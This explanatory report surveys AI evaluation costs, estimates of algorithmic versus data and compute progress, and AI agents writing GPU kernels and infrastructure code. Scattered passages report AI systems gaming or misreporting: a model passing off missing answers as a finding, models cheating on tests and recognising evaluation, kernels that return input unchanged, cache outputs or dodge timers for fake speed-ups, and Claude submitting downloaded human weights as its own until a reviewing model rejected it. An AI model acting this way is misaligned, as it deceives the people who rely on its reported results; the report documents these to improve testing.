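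To find out how such scores relate to real work, Epoch tested models on its own work. In the October 2026 round, it gave six models 11 tasks, such as designing graphics, drafting short research reports and planning experiments. Each model had about as much background as a new employee, its own workspace and one attempt without help. People then graded the results by the standards they would apply to a colleague. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 65% each, but that a person who handed in the same work would have had to revise or redo it.

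An automatic grader could often miss the failures. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a finding about the models it was testing. Fable 5.1 made a chart so crowded that it was hard to read, despite having many examples of Epoch's style. Both models did better on coding and data analysis, where it is clearer what a good result looks like. Epoch had already removed one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try.

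In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) repeated the exercise in November with newer models. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 were roughly tied at the top of Epoch's index, but on Epoch's own work Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task. The models also preferred their own output to better human work, which is a good reason to have people do the grading.

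The 17-point gap is large, but it comes from only 11 tasks. If the difference between the two models had a standard deviation of about 25 points across tasks, the gap's standard error would be 7.5 points, and 17 points would be barely enough to rule out chance. All the work also came from one small research organisation.

Another test of professional work ranks the same two models in the opposite order. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, finance and biology, but describes it as bad at software engineering. Part of its lead came from tasks meant to test alignment, on which Astra scored 37.6% and Fable 9.3%, according to *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Mowshowitz also reports that most users' feedback on Astra was negative because, although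 it solves very hard problems, it often misjudges what people want. Realistic tasks do not seem to remove the benchmark lottery, since somebody still has to choose which work to include.

### What evaluation costs

Tests of this kind are expensive. Hugging Face's April 2026 article *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* describes a project that spent about $40,000 on 21,730 agent runs, or about $1.84 per run, across nine models and nine benchmarks. At that price, comparing two agents to within one point on 19,000 tasks would cost about $70,000. Few agent tests have close to that many tasks. One in the project had only 45, each based on a different research paper.

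Fixed sets of questions are much easier to shorten. Researchers found they could cut the computation for one large collection of language tests by a factor of 100 to 200 and still rank the models in nearly the same order. Another group estimated scores on MMLU's 14,000 questions to within about two points by using only 100. They chose the most informative questions and used a statistical model to predict how the tested model would answer the rest. A short test can separate models that are far apart, but close comparisons still need thousands of questions, because an error of two points is too large for deciding whether a small change to the training data helped.

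Agent tests can be cut by a factor of only about 2 to 3.5. The best method found so far keeps the tasks that 30–70% of earlier attempts passed, since a task that every agent passes or every agent fails doesn't help rank them. But each remaining task still takes many steps, and its result can vary considerably between runs.

In an example from Hugging Face, an agent's success rate fell from 60% on a single run to 25% when it had to succeed in all eight runs. If it had a 60% chance on every task, it would pass all eight runs only 1.7% of the time. It must have been reliable on some tasks and lucky on others, a difference that can't be seen from a single run. Running the $40,000 project eight times would cost about $320,000.

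In some areas of science, testing costs more than training. The Well is a collection of 16 datasets of physical simulations, such as supernova explosions and fluid flow. To evaluate a new network design on it, researchers train the design 80 times for 12 hours each on an H100, which takes 960 GPU-hours and costs about $2,400. No general method exists for shortening tests like this, because every result requires a newly trained model.

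These sums are small for a company that spends $50–100 million on training a model, even if it has to pay them again for many versions. They are a more serious obstacle for universities and independent testers. Spending more does not always raise the success rate. On a set of 300 web tasks, one combination of model and harness cost $1,577 and succeeded 40% of the time, while another cost $171 and succeeded 42%.

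Outside testers are short of time as well as money. Some told Axios in July 2026 that they had days instead of weeks to study a model before its release (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*). They often have to share one connection to the model, with capped usage. Chris Canal, whose company EquiStamp was asked for a harder cybersecurity test, said that building it responsibly would mean buying unpublished software flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each. For a test with 50 flaws, that would come to $2.5–5 million, not including the cost of running it.

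Lawrence Chan, formerly of the evaluation group METR, added that models increasingly cheat on tests and recognise when they are taking one. He thinks testers face short deadlines and limited access because companies let them in voluntarily, so they have to stay on good terms with the companies. These problems probably do little to slow the models' development, but they make it more likely that a dangerous ability will go unnoticed until after release.

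### Did flawed tests slow progress?

AI has improved very quickly despite all these faults in its tests, which is a strong objection to the idea that measurement holds it back. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. By the summer, Claude Fable 5 had reached 88%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. The later figure is for a revised version of the tier, but no plausible revision or sampling error could explain such a large gain. There is also evidence from outside benchmarks, such as OpenAI's matrix multiplication result, which has a proof that a program can check.

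People have also kept replacing tests that became too easy. Mantell and Stewart describe a new one based on *Slay the Spire*, a strategy game with adjustable difficulty. In six months, the best models went from struggling to win at all to winning over 90% of games at the basic level. At the hardest level, the best model won only 20%, compared with an estimated 85% for top human players, so the game can keep measuring progress for a while.

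This record is good evidence against a ceiling. Developers can notice a gain of 50 points without a precise test, and they can expect some improvement from more computing power without testing every detail. For small changes, they also have finer measures than the share of correct answers. The Olmo 3 team, for example, measured how improbable the right answer was under the model.

It is much weaker evidence against delay, because nobody knows how fast developers would have moved with better tests. It is also compatible with selection. Progress has been fastest in areas like mathematics, where a program can check the answer. Epoch's models did worst at designing experiments and interpreting results, which are hard to mark. Those tasks may be harder for AI, but developers have also had fewer good ways to tell whether models were improving at them.

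The size of any delay depends on where progress comes from. If most of it comes from a few large improvements and more computing power, crude tests cause little delay. If it comes from hundreds of changes that each add a fraction of a point, a laboratory with precise tests could progress much faster than one with the same ideas and chips but cruder tests.

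## How much progress came from data, model design and scale?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) names computing power, algorithms and data as the inputs that drive AI progress. Computing power is the easiest to count, and for the largest training runs it has grown about fivefold a year. Researchers usually measure improvements in algorithms and data by how much computing power they save. A new method's compute-equivalent gain, f(C), is the factor by which it reduces the training operations needed to match a model trained with the old method on C operations. If the new method needs 10<sup>20</sup> operations to match an old run of 10<sup>21</sup>, the gain at that size is 10.

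Most estimates treat the efficiency gain from better algorithms as a single number. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) treats it as a function of training compute, C, because an improvement may be scale-dependent, saving, for example, half the operations in a small run and 99% in a large one.

### The 22,000-fold estimate

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, produced the best-known estimate. They collected the results of 231 language models on Wikipedia and news text, along with each model's publication date, number of parameters N and number of training tokens D. They started from a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's loss from its size and its training data:

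L = E + A/N<sup>α</sup> + B/D<sup>β</sup>

E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is partly unpredictable. The other terms shrink as the model and its dataset grow. To represent progress, Ho and colleagues multiplied N and D by factors that grow exponentially with the publication date. In the formula, a 2020 model is then equivalent to a larger 2015 model trained on more text. They tried about 90 versions of the formula and chose one that gave good predictions of the loss for models left out of the fit.

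In the published version of their paper, Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, with a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months. At 7.5 months, one of their central estimates, it would have halved 14.4 times from 2014 to 2023, falling by a factor of about 22,000. Gundlach and colleagues describe this figure as covering 2012 to 2023. Over the nine years from 2014, a halving time of 22 months would give a factor of 30, and one of two months would give 18 quadrillion. Ho and colleagues call the 22,000 a naive extrapolation and point out that their data contains no direct example of even a 10,000-fold gain.

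They also estimate that training compute grew about a million-fold over the same period. These factors multiply, so we can compare their logarithms. The base-10 logarithm of 22,000 is 4.3 and that of a million is 6, so compute accounts for 58% of the total and everything else for 42%. "Everything else" includes data, because the method can't separate the effect of a better dataset from that of an algorithm that learns more from the same one.

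The formula also assumes that all laboratories have equally good methods in any given year. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, argues that this assumption could seriously distort the result. If laboratories with better methods use less data, the models trained on the most data will look unimpressive. The fit then underestimates the effect of data and attributes too much progress to the passage of time, which represents better algorithms in the formula. In one of his simulations, a true rate of progress of 45% a year was estimated as 93%. When laboratories with better methods used more data instead, the estimate was 16.5%.

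The exponent β is about 0.37 in controlled experiments but about 0.04 in the fit by Ho and colleagues. The estimated rate of progress is inversely proportional to β, so Whitfill's first guess is that the estimate is about nine times too high. At a ninth of that rate, the compute requirement would halve every six years, and the gain from 2014 to 2023 would be about threefold.

That correction is probably too large. Ho and colleagues left E out of the formula they actually fitted. Omitting it tends to shrink the estimated effects of data and time together, so it could explain part of the low exponent without making the estimated rate of progress wrong. Whitfill himself says the two exponents could differ for many other reasons.

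### Two changes that grew with scale

Gundlach and colleagues ran experiments to try to account for the 22,000-fold gain. They took a small modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters and replaced one component at a time with an older or alternative version. The largest gain, 1.87-fold, came from normalising the numbers before each layer instead of after it. A better optimiser, the rule for adjusting the weights, gave a 1.67-fold gain, and a newer way of encoding each token's position gave a 1.44-fold gain. The choice of learning-rate schedule made almost no difference.

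The gains were smaller in combination. Multiplying the separately measured gains from four changes made since the original transformer gives 3.55-fold, but reversing all four at once showed a combined gain of only 1.33-fold. Gundlach and colleagues compare reversing a single change in a modern model to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might run worse than it did in the Model T. Even including the switch from LSTMs to transformers, the total gain at this scale was 7.9-fold.

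They then trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes and measured how quickly the loss fell as compute increased. After subtracting an E of 1.9, the loss fell as C<sup>−0.067</sup> for LSTMs and C<sup>−0.093</sup> for transformers. To match an LSTM trained with C operations, a transformer needs a number of operations proportional to C<sup>0.067/0.093</sup>, or C<sup>0.72</sup>. The gain is therefore proportional to C<sup>0.28</sup>, so it nearly doubles each time the LSTM's compute grows tenfold.

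In the experiments, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with compute, from a factor of 7.9 to 29. Extrapolating this trend gives a factor of about 77 at 2017 compute levels. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that a typical notable model in 2023 used 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations, and at that scale they credit the switch from LSTMs to early transformers with a factor of 352. Correcting the balance between model size and training data, the only other change whose benefit depended on scale, contributed a factor of 3.7. All the remaining changes together contributed a factor of about 2.6, mostly from mixture-of-experts, for which they used other researchers' estimates.

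The reconstructed total gain is 3,360-fold, which has a base-10 logarithm of 3.53. The two scale-dependent changes, of 352-fold and 3.7-fold, have logarithms of 2.55 and 0.57. Together they make up 3.12/3.53, or 88%, of the gain on a logarithmic scale, and the switch to transformers alone (352-fold) makes up 72%.

Ho and colleagues credited the transformer with a gain of only about 7. Their formula treated its advantage as nearly fixed, so any growth in that advantage would have shown up as general progress over time. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* illustrates this with a hypothetical field that switches to transformers in 2018 and then changes only the amount of compute. The transformer's advantage over LSTMs keeps growing as compute increases, so the method shows steady algorithmic progress even though the algorithms stay the same after 2018.

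*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives an extreme example, in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. With A at 1,000 and T at 100, capability is 10,000. Raising T tenfold, to 1,000, raises capability a hundredfold, to 1,000,000. An economist who assumed that capability was proportional to compute would attribute the remaining tenfold gain to better algorithms, although A did not change.

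The total of 3,360 is much less certain than the direction of the effect. The scaling experiments used models with at most 29 million parameters, and the extrapolation covers at least four orders of magnitude. Changing the gap between the two exponents by up to 25% in either direction, with the lines held in place at 10<sup>16</sup> operations, gives totals from 485 to 35,860. The first version of the paper put the total at 6,930. The two scale-dependent changes still account for most of the reconstructed gain across these variations, but the reconstruction leaves out better data and better tokenisers.

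The experiments may also understate how fast a well-tuned LSTM improves with compute, because researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers and published very little on scaling LSTMs. But the experiments used passages of only 128 tokens, and transformers probably have a larger advantage on longer ones. Earlier studies disagree about whether a network's design affects these exponents, though a 2021 study of speech models also found that transformers improved faster than LSTMs.

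### An error that small experiments concealed

Training compute C is about 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, so a developer with a fixed amount of compute can train a large model on a little text or a small model on a lot. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI ran experiments to find the best balance and recommended that N grow as C<sup>0.73</sup> and D only as C<sup>0.27</sup>. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that N and D should grow at about the same rate. The newer rule is named after their model, Chinchilla.

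Gundlach and colleagues worked out what it would cost to follow Kaplan's rule if the Chinchilla formula is right. Their equations give these results:

| Training operations | Kaplan's rule | Chinchilla rule | Extra compute from using Kaplan's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>19</sup> | 270 million parameters, 6 billion tokens | 230 million parameters, 7 billion tokens | About 1% |
| 10<sup>22</sup> | 41 billion parameters, 40 billion tokens | 5 billion parameters, 320 billion tokens | 3.4 times as much |
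| 10<sup>24</sup> | 1.2 trillion parameters, 140 billion tokens | 41 billion parameters, 4 trillion tokens | 18 times as much |

At 10<sup>19</sup> operations, the two rules give almost the same model size, so an experiment of that size would hardly reveal the mistake. Later researchers traced the mistake to details that mattered most in small models. Kaplan's team had not counted the parameters that turn tokens into lists of numbers, which make up a large share of a small model. They had also started training with a warm-up period of fixed length, during which the weights change slowly.

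*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that the correction took two years partly because finding it required many large training runs, and partly because the error did little harm until models became very large. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimates that the DeepMind experiments took about 10<sup>23</sup> operations. A researcher could have proposed the Chinchilla rule in 2020, but a small laboratory could not have run the tests needed to show that it was better.

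Developers probably lost less efficiency in practice than the last row of the table suggests, because they did not follow Kaplan's rule exactly. At GPT-3's level of compute, the rule gives about 500 billion parameters, but OpenAI used 175 billion. Ho and colleagues estimate the gain from the correction at two- to fourfold for the largest models of the time. The Chinchilla ratio is not fixed either, because the best combination of model size and data depends on the compute budget and the fitted exponents, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains.

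### Yearly recipes and yearly datasets

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argued in 2025 that much of what people call algorithmic progress is progress in data. His main example is Qwen3, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. It has almost the same design and training method as Meta's Llama 2, from 2023, but performs far better. He also points to laboratories' spending on data. Two suppliers, Scale AI and Surge AI, each had revenue of around $1 billion.

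Millidge compares the result to the Flynn effect, the rise in IQ scores over the twentieth century. He argues that Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages, whereas newer models have been trained on huge numbers of synthetic questions similar to those in the tests, though he admits he has no detailed evidence. The Qwen3 example also doesn't isolate the effect of data, because Alibaba trained Qwen3 on about 36 trillion tokens and Meta trained Llama 2 on 2 trillion. For models of equal size, that is about 18 times as much compute.

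As a better test, he proposed training an old and a new design on both old and new data, with the same compute, to see where the gains come from. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, and J. Han published a similar experiment in September 2026. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose a published model recipe (a network design with its optimiser and settings) and a public dataset. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo 2. The datasets ranged from OpenWebText, which has about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had recommended, to the heavily filtered UltraFineWeb.

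Patel and Han trained combinations of these from scratch using between 10<sup>17</sup> and 10<sup>19</sup> operations, looking for the best balance of parameters and tokens each time. All the models used the same tokeniser and maximum passage length. Comparing each model's loss on its own data would have meant little because the datasets differed, so Patel and Han compared the models on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice.

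At 10<sup>19</sup> operations, six years of better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and six years of better recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Data accounts for about two-thirds of the combined gain on a logarithmic scale. Patel and Han describe the two effects as mostly independent. Across all 49 combinations of dataset and recipe, a model that added a fixed effect for each dataset to one for each recipe explained 88% of the variation in scores.

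Their other figures suggest that the savings from data and recipes overlap more. If the savings were fully independent, the newest recipe with the newest data would need 44 times less compute than the 2019 pair. The measured saving was 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times over six years. As in the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, multiplying the separate gains overstates the total. With the best data already in use, the best recipe cut the compute needed by only about 20%.

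Patel and Han warn against applying these results to large models. Their largest runs used about one ten-millionth of the 10<sup>26</sup> operations used to train a current frontier model. Careful data selection helps small models more than large ones. Many changes to model recipes keep large networks stable or make it practical to process long passages, and small experiments show little or none of this benefit. They think the main value of work on models was making larger training runs possible.

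The choice of tests also affected the results. Models trained on The Pile, a 2020 dataset, did worse than those trained on OpenWebText, probably because The Pile's many research papers, legal documents and computer programs do little to help with multiple-choice questions in everyday English. The experiment also left out synthetic data, new material from paid experts and reinforcement learning, which are central to Millidge's argument. It therefore supports the narrower claim that better selection of existing web text matters a lot for small models.

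Data still matters in much larger runs. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) cites Nvidia's results for models with 8 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens, which took almost 5,000 times as much compute as Patel and Han's largest runs. The average score on ten tests was 53.2 with FineWeb-Edu, 57.0 with DCLM and 60.1 with the high-quality part of Nemotron-CC. This 6.9-point gap is larger than the improvement from the new network component that the paper proposes, although one component is a much smaller change than six years of work on model design.

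Karpathy's nanochat, a small open program for training language models, can train a model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73 of computing. Training GPT-2 in 2019 cost about $43,000. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* attributes this 600-fold saving to factors of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from more efficient use of the chips and 8 from better data. These factors are guesses that fit the total, so they show only that this account is plausible.

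### Does the loss register better data?

Gundlach and colleagues explain most of the factor of 22,000 without counting better data, leaving a factor of only 6.5 unexplained. Data may still have contributed more than that, because both studies measure how well a model predicts a particular kind of text, and better data may improve other things. For example, a change of dataset might help a model answer more exam questions but make it slightly worse at predicting ordinary web pages, which would count as a step backwards if progress were measured by loss on web text.

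In an online discussion of the paper, co-author Alex Fogelson said the team does not claim that data must account for the remaining gap, or that it explains improvements in capability more broadly. Patel and Han's factor of 12 may overstate what better data does for other tasks, because a dataset that resembles the tests can raise scores more than it raises general ability.

### Why the estimates disagree

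The main estimates differ in what they measure and at what scale:

| Study | Measure | Compute | Period | Reduction in compute needed | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Loss on Wikipedia and news text | Varies by model | 2014–2023 | 22,000 | 3.0 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, measured | Loss on web text | About 10<sup>15</sup> | 2012–2023 | 7.9 | 1.2 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, extrapolated | Loss on web text | 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> | 2012–2023 | 3,360 | 2.1 |
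| Patel and Han | Ten easy tests | Up to 10<sup>19</sup> | 2019–2025 | 15 | 1.6 |
| Mertens and colleagues | MMLU-Pro exam | Varies by model | Early 2023 to late 2024 | 7.5 | About 3.4 |

The last row comes from Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson's *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026). They analysed 809 models and separated the effects of compute, progress shared by the whole field, and lasting differences between companies. The shared gain of 7.5 covers anything that raised exam scores, including better data and training after the main run.

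Part of the disagreement comes from the baseline, since the same models can show rapid progress against one baseline and none against another. Gundlach and colleagues consider a case in which developers build ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers and change nothing else. They calculate that the compute-equivalent gain of these models rises by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but stays at 2 when measured against ordinary transformers of the same size.

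The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with compute, while the advantage of strict data filtering shrinks and may eventually reverse. Small experiments therefore tend to make data look more important, while extrapolations to large scale make model design look more important. Nobody has published a comparison of old and new recipes, each trained on both old and new data, at close to the size of a frontier model.

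Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of the best models' performance to compute. GPT-4.5, the top model in their last period, used nearly 5,000 times as much compute as Llama 2 70B, the top model in their first. That starting point is low, since GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and was larger and better than Llama 2. Even so, compute clearly grew by much more than the shared gain of 7.5 times.

Differences between companies mattered much more among smaller models. Microsoft's models appeared to use compute 60 times as efficiently as those of small developers. Microsoft's Phi models learn largely from synthetic text, which fits Millidge's argument, though it also fits his comparison with the Flynn effect. After adjusting for company and date, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency were still 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th.

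In a 2026 article for Epoch AI, Anson Ho revised his earlier estimate. He now guesses that the compute needed for a given capability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50 times, when training after the main run is included. He thinks better data and scale-dependent changes both played a large part. Capabilities had kept improving over the previous year with little growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale-dependent changes. But he is not fully convinced by either explanation.

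His rate may be faster partly because researchers usually count only the small model's training compute when a small model learns from a large model's answers. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's abilities for about 3% of its training compute, but could not have existed without that larger model. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which combines many tests into one scale, also gives a very wide range of estimates, and it had too little data to check whether the gains depended on scale.

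### What did new ideas need?

Barnett estimates how much compute it took to develop 36 innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 by adding up the operations in the experiments that each original paper reports. About half needed no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2, a tiny amount by current standards. The experiments in the original transformer paper took about 4 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations and ran on one machine with eight GPUs.

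Nine of the innovations took almost no operations to test, because most of them were ways of doing the same calculation more efficiently, and a short run was enough to check that. But seven of the nine still used clusters equivalent to between 5 and 480 H100s, mostly to test ways of dividing a model among many chips. A researcher with one GPU could have had the same ideas but not tested them.

These figures probably understate the compute the innovations required. Barnett counts only the experiments in published papers, so he leaves out failed attempts and later tests at full scale. He also gives every innovation equal weight, whether the saving was 5% or 100-fold. The compute used in these experiments grew about 2.5-fold a year, and 12 of the 36 innovations needed more than 10<sup>22</sup> operations.

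Still, the list suggests that many good ideas can start on modest hardware, though showing that they matter is often harder. The transformer did well in small experiments, but much of its value appeared only at larger scale. An idea that looked slightly worse than its rivals at 10<sup>19</sup> operations and much better at 10<sup>24</sup> would probably have been abandoned early, and nobody knows how many such ideas there have been.

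Barnett classifies 13 of the 36 innovations on his list as more efficient ways of performing mathematically equivalent operations. One of them, FlashAttention, slightly increases the number of operations. A measure based on operations does not capture these improvements. They make more computing power usable, so the other studies count their benefit as scale, while better data pipelines usually count as algorithmic progress. Infrastructure's contribution is therefore spread across both categories, and dividing progress between algorithms and compute cannot show how large it was.

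The comparison between transformers and LSTMs has the same gap. Gundlach and colleagues count operations, but an LSTM performs them much more slowly on a GPU. Even an LSTM that matched a transformer's performance with the same number of operations would have taken far longer to train. Their figure of 352 does not include that difference.

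## Can AI systems do the infrastructure work themselves?

AI systems can already do a good deal of the infrastructure work, especially when a program can score each attempt. They have made the most progress on kernels, where a test takes seconds and the goal is to improve a single number.

### How an agent writes a kernel

To speed up a kernel, an agent repeatedly changes the code, compiles it, checks that the output is still correct and times it. *AutoKernel* (2026) describes a system that puts each version through five stages of correctness tests. The system then keeps that version, returns to the previous one or moves on to another kernel.

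AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, applies the same loop to many programs at once. As *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains, a programmer supplies instructions, initial code and an evaluator that scores new code. Language models propose changes, and the best correct programs go into a database that later prompts draw on.

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that the AlphaEvolve system made one matrix multiplication kernel 23% faster, which cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by 1%. This implies that the kernel took up only about 5% of training time, so no speedup to it could have saved more than about 5%. The system also made a FlashAttention kernel up to 32.5% faster and found a scheduling rule that recovers 0.7% of Google's computing power. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) describes the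 system as a regular tool for designing new TPUs.

Newer models need much less expert guidance. In *JustGoal*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.1 a short prompt to write a kernel at least 1.2 times as fast as an existing one without looking at the existing code. The model had to write its own tests. On Nvidia's B200, the model's kernels were faster than the best human-maintained library for 8 of 10 operations.

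One of its runs lasted 8.9 hours. The kernel to beat, which another AI agent had written for a contest, took 125 microseconds. Fable's first version took 302. It estimated that a kernel in the programming language it was using could not take less than about 146 microseconds, so it switched to a lower-level language and reached 154. It then judged that this approach was close to a memory limit and moved part of the calculation to the tensor cores. This first slowed the kernel to 235 microseconds, but the final version took about 96. An agent that rejected every change that slowed the kernel would have missed this improvement.

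Kernel speed varied widely by model. Across 12 test cases, kernels written by Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 0.51 times the speed of the reference kernels, compared with 0.67 for Opus 5 and 1.18 for Fable 5.1.

### False speed-ups

Some reported speed-ups come from flaws in the tests. KernelBench, a set of 250 kernel-writing problems, originally checked each kernel on random numbers between 0 and 1. One problem asked for ReLU, which changes only negative numbers, so a kernel could pass by returning its input unchanged. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5.5's kernel did this whenever the input had the same dimensions as the test input, and the benchmark recorded a 374-fold speed-up.

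Zhang and colleagues added tests with larger, smaller and negative numbers. They also let PyTorch, the baseline, use the tensor cores for 32-bit matrix multiplication, which takes a single setting and slightly reduces precision. With both changes, GPT-5.5's average speed fell from 1.43 times PyTorch's to 0.88 times, and none of the seven models beat PyTorch on average. Most of the drop came from the fairer baseline, not from the added tests catching kernels that relied on tricks. The models wrote each kernel in one attempt, without timing and revising it, so the results are only weak evidence of what an agent can do in several hours.

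Timing code can also be flawed. *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) describes a kernel that puts its work in a separate queue, which the timer doesn't wait for. The timer stops almost at once, and the answer may still be ready by the time the test checks it. In *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026), agents working on a mixture-of-experts kernel reported speed-ups of more than 1,000 times. A kernel could save its output from the first run and return it on later runs. The team added rules against such tricks to every agent's instructions.

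Chen and colleagues retested their agents' kernels independently. Of 38 kernels that Fable 5.1 had written for inputs of one fixed size, 34 passed. A model can therefore usually write an adequate test when it has a slow, simple version of the calculation to compare against, but an engineer would still need to check the result before relying on it.

### Common and unusual algorithms

If agents only polish kernels that people have already tuned, they will strengthen the designs that won the hardware lottery. If they can also write good kernels for neglected designs, they will weaken its effect. The results from Chen and colleagues give some reason to expect the second. Here are six of the ten operations:

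| Operation | Speed of Fable's kernels relative to the best human-maintained library |
|---|---|
| FlashAttention-4, computing the output | 0.77 |
| Kimi Delta Attention | 0.99 |
| FlashAttention-4, computing corrections for training | 1.14 |
| DeepSeek's sparse attention | 1.66 |
| Mixture-of-experts with 8-bit numbers | 1.79 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 2.34 |

The agent did worst on FlashAttention, which specialists have redesigned for each new chip. It did best on Gated DeltaNet, which, like a state-space model, summarises earlier tokens in a state of fixed size. The agent only matched the library on Kimi Delta Attention, a close relative of Gated DeltaNet, so a kernel's unfamiliarity alone does not predict the gain. Other agents have beaten the libraries on FlashAttention-4 (1.18 times as fast) and Kimi Delta Attention (1.27 times).

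Agents also seem useful on chips that fewer programmers work with. *Xe-Forge* (2026) reports that attention kernels for Intel GPUs became 2 to 13.3 times faster. This is a much larger gain than AlphaEvolve's 32.5%, probably because the starting code was further from the chip's performance limit. By the end of October 2026, kernels from the system in *ForgeKernel* (2026) ranked first on public leaderboards for three of Huawei's Ascend chips.

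However, all six operations in the table belong to designs that AI companies already use. Benchmarks need a good human-written kernel for comparison, so they tend to leave out neglected designs. A better test of the hardware lottery would be to give an agent a week to speed up a capsule network, then see whether the network trains fast enough for a fair trial. An agent could remove much of the copying that slowed capsule networks down, but it couldn't exceed the limits that memory and arithmetic place on any program. Sparse networks with irregular zeros might therefore remain slow.

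Results on real workloads have also been less impressive. *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?* (2026) tested six coding agents on 30 operations taken from records of models in commercial use. The agents reached at most about 10% of the speed allowed by the roofline bound. The paper attributes the gap mainly to missing specialist knowledge, and its own agent, which has a library of such knowledge, matched or beat hand-tuned kernels in a case study. A few months later, Chen and colleagues found no consistent benefit from a similar library, but they tested it on only a few cases. Telling Fable to use a standard profiling tool, which shows where a kernel loses time, helped in all three cases they tried.

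Agents also do worse when a kernel must work well for inputs of many sizes. When Fable had to cover every size in an operation's benchmark, the average speed of its kernels fell from 1.18 to 0.71 times that of the reference kernels. This would matter to a company serving many kinds of request, but a researcher trying out a new idea may need only one size. If writing a kernel takes a night instead of weeks of an expert's time, researchers can give many more ideas a first trial.

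### Larger changes to AI software

*InfraDev* (Deng, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 36 real changes to three widely used programs: Megatron-LM for training, vLLM for running models and verl for reinforcement learning. The changes affected an average of 17 files and about 1,800 lines, and agents had 2.5 hours to reproduce each one from a description of what it should do. GPT-6 Sol did best, completing 38.9% of the tasks. Each of the six models tested completed only one of the ten vLLM tasks.

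The AI systems would have scored higher on the developers' own tests. Of the 15 changes meant to save time, memory or communication, 13 came with no test of the saving. For example, one change to verl sends only the weights that have changed since the last update, but a program that sent all 65,536 weights when only 655 had changed would still pass the developers' tests. Deng and colleagues had an agent write incorrect solutions that passed the existing tests, then write new tests to catch them. The new tests rejected 32% of the submissions that had passed all the original tests.

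The tasks are harder than most daily work because the team chose only changes of at least 1,000 lines. The team also didn't test Claude models, and it gave each agent one attempt.

Agents do better with more time and a score to improve. *Infrathon* (Hu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) gave six models 12 or 24 hours on each of 25 tasks, from single kernels to whole training systems. Claude Opus 5.5 won 17 tasks and GPT-6 Astra won six. In 135 of the 150 runs, the best score improved during the second half, though the typical gain was only about 3%. On the largest tasks, the best of four shorter runs, each a quarter of the length, reached on average only 77% of the score of one long run.

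Claude's most striking result was in compressing the keys and values that a video model stores while generating a long clip. Its method compressed them about 19.9-fold, compared with about 6.8-fold for a human-designed method, and the resulting videos were closer to those generated without compression. The human-designed method groups similar entries and stores how each differs from its group, rounding the numbers one at a time. Claude's method first rearranges these differences so that a few numbers carry most of the information, then gives common values shorter codes. Both steps have been standard in data compression for decades, but using them here improved on what specialists had built.

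Claude had earlier downloaded the human method's weights from the internet and submitted them as its own. A second AI model, which reviewed submissions for rule violations, rejected that attempt.

### Preparing data

Language models already score web pages and write synthetic text, but building a whole data pipeline is harder. In *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline*, Horstmann, Lin and colleagues (2026) asked agents to build software for fruit fly experiments. In these experiments, scientists switch the flies' neurons on or off with light and film the results. The pipeline has seven stages, from tracking the flies to testing whether their gait changed. A stage can take an expert from hours to months to build.

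Agents had three attempts at each stage, and none completed the whole pipeline. They calculated features of the flies' movement and identified walking in nearly every attempt, and most could locate 21 points on a fly's body with the required accuracy. But no agent reliably tracked whole flies when they overlapped, and only one combination of model and harness ever divided leg movements into steps successfully.

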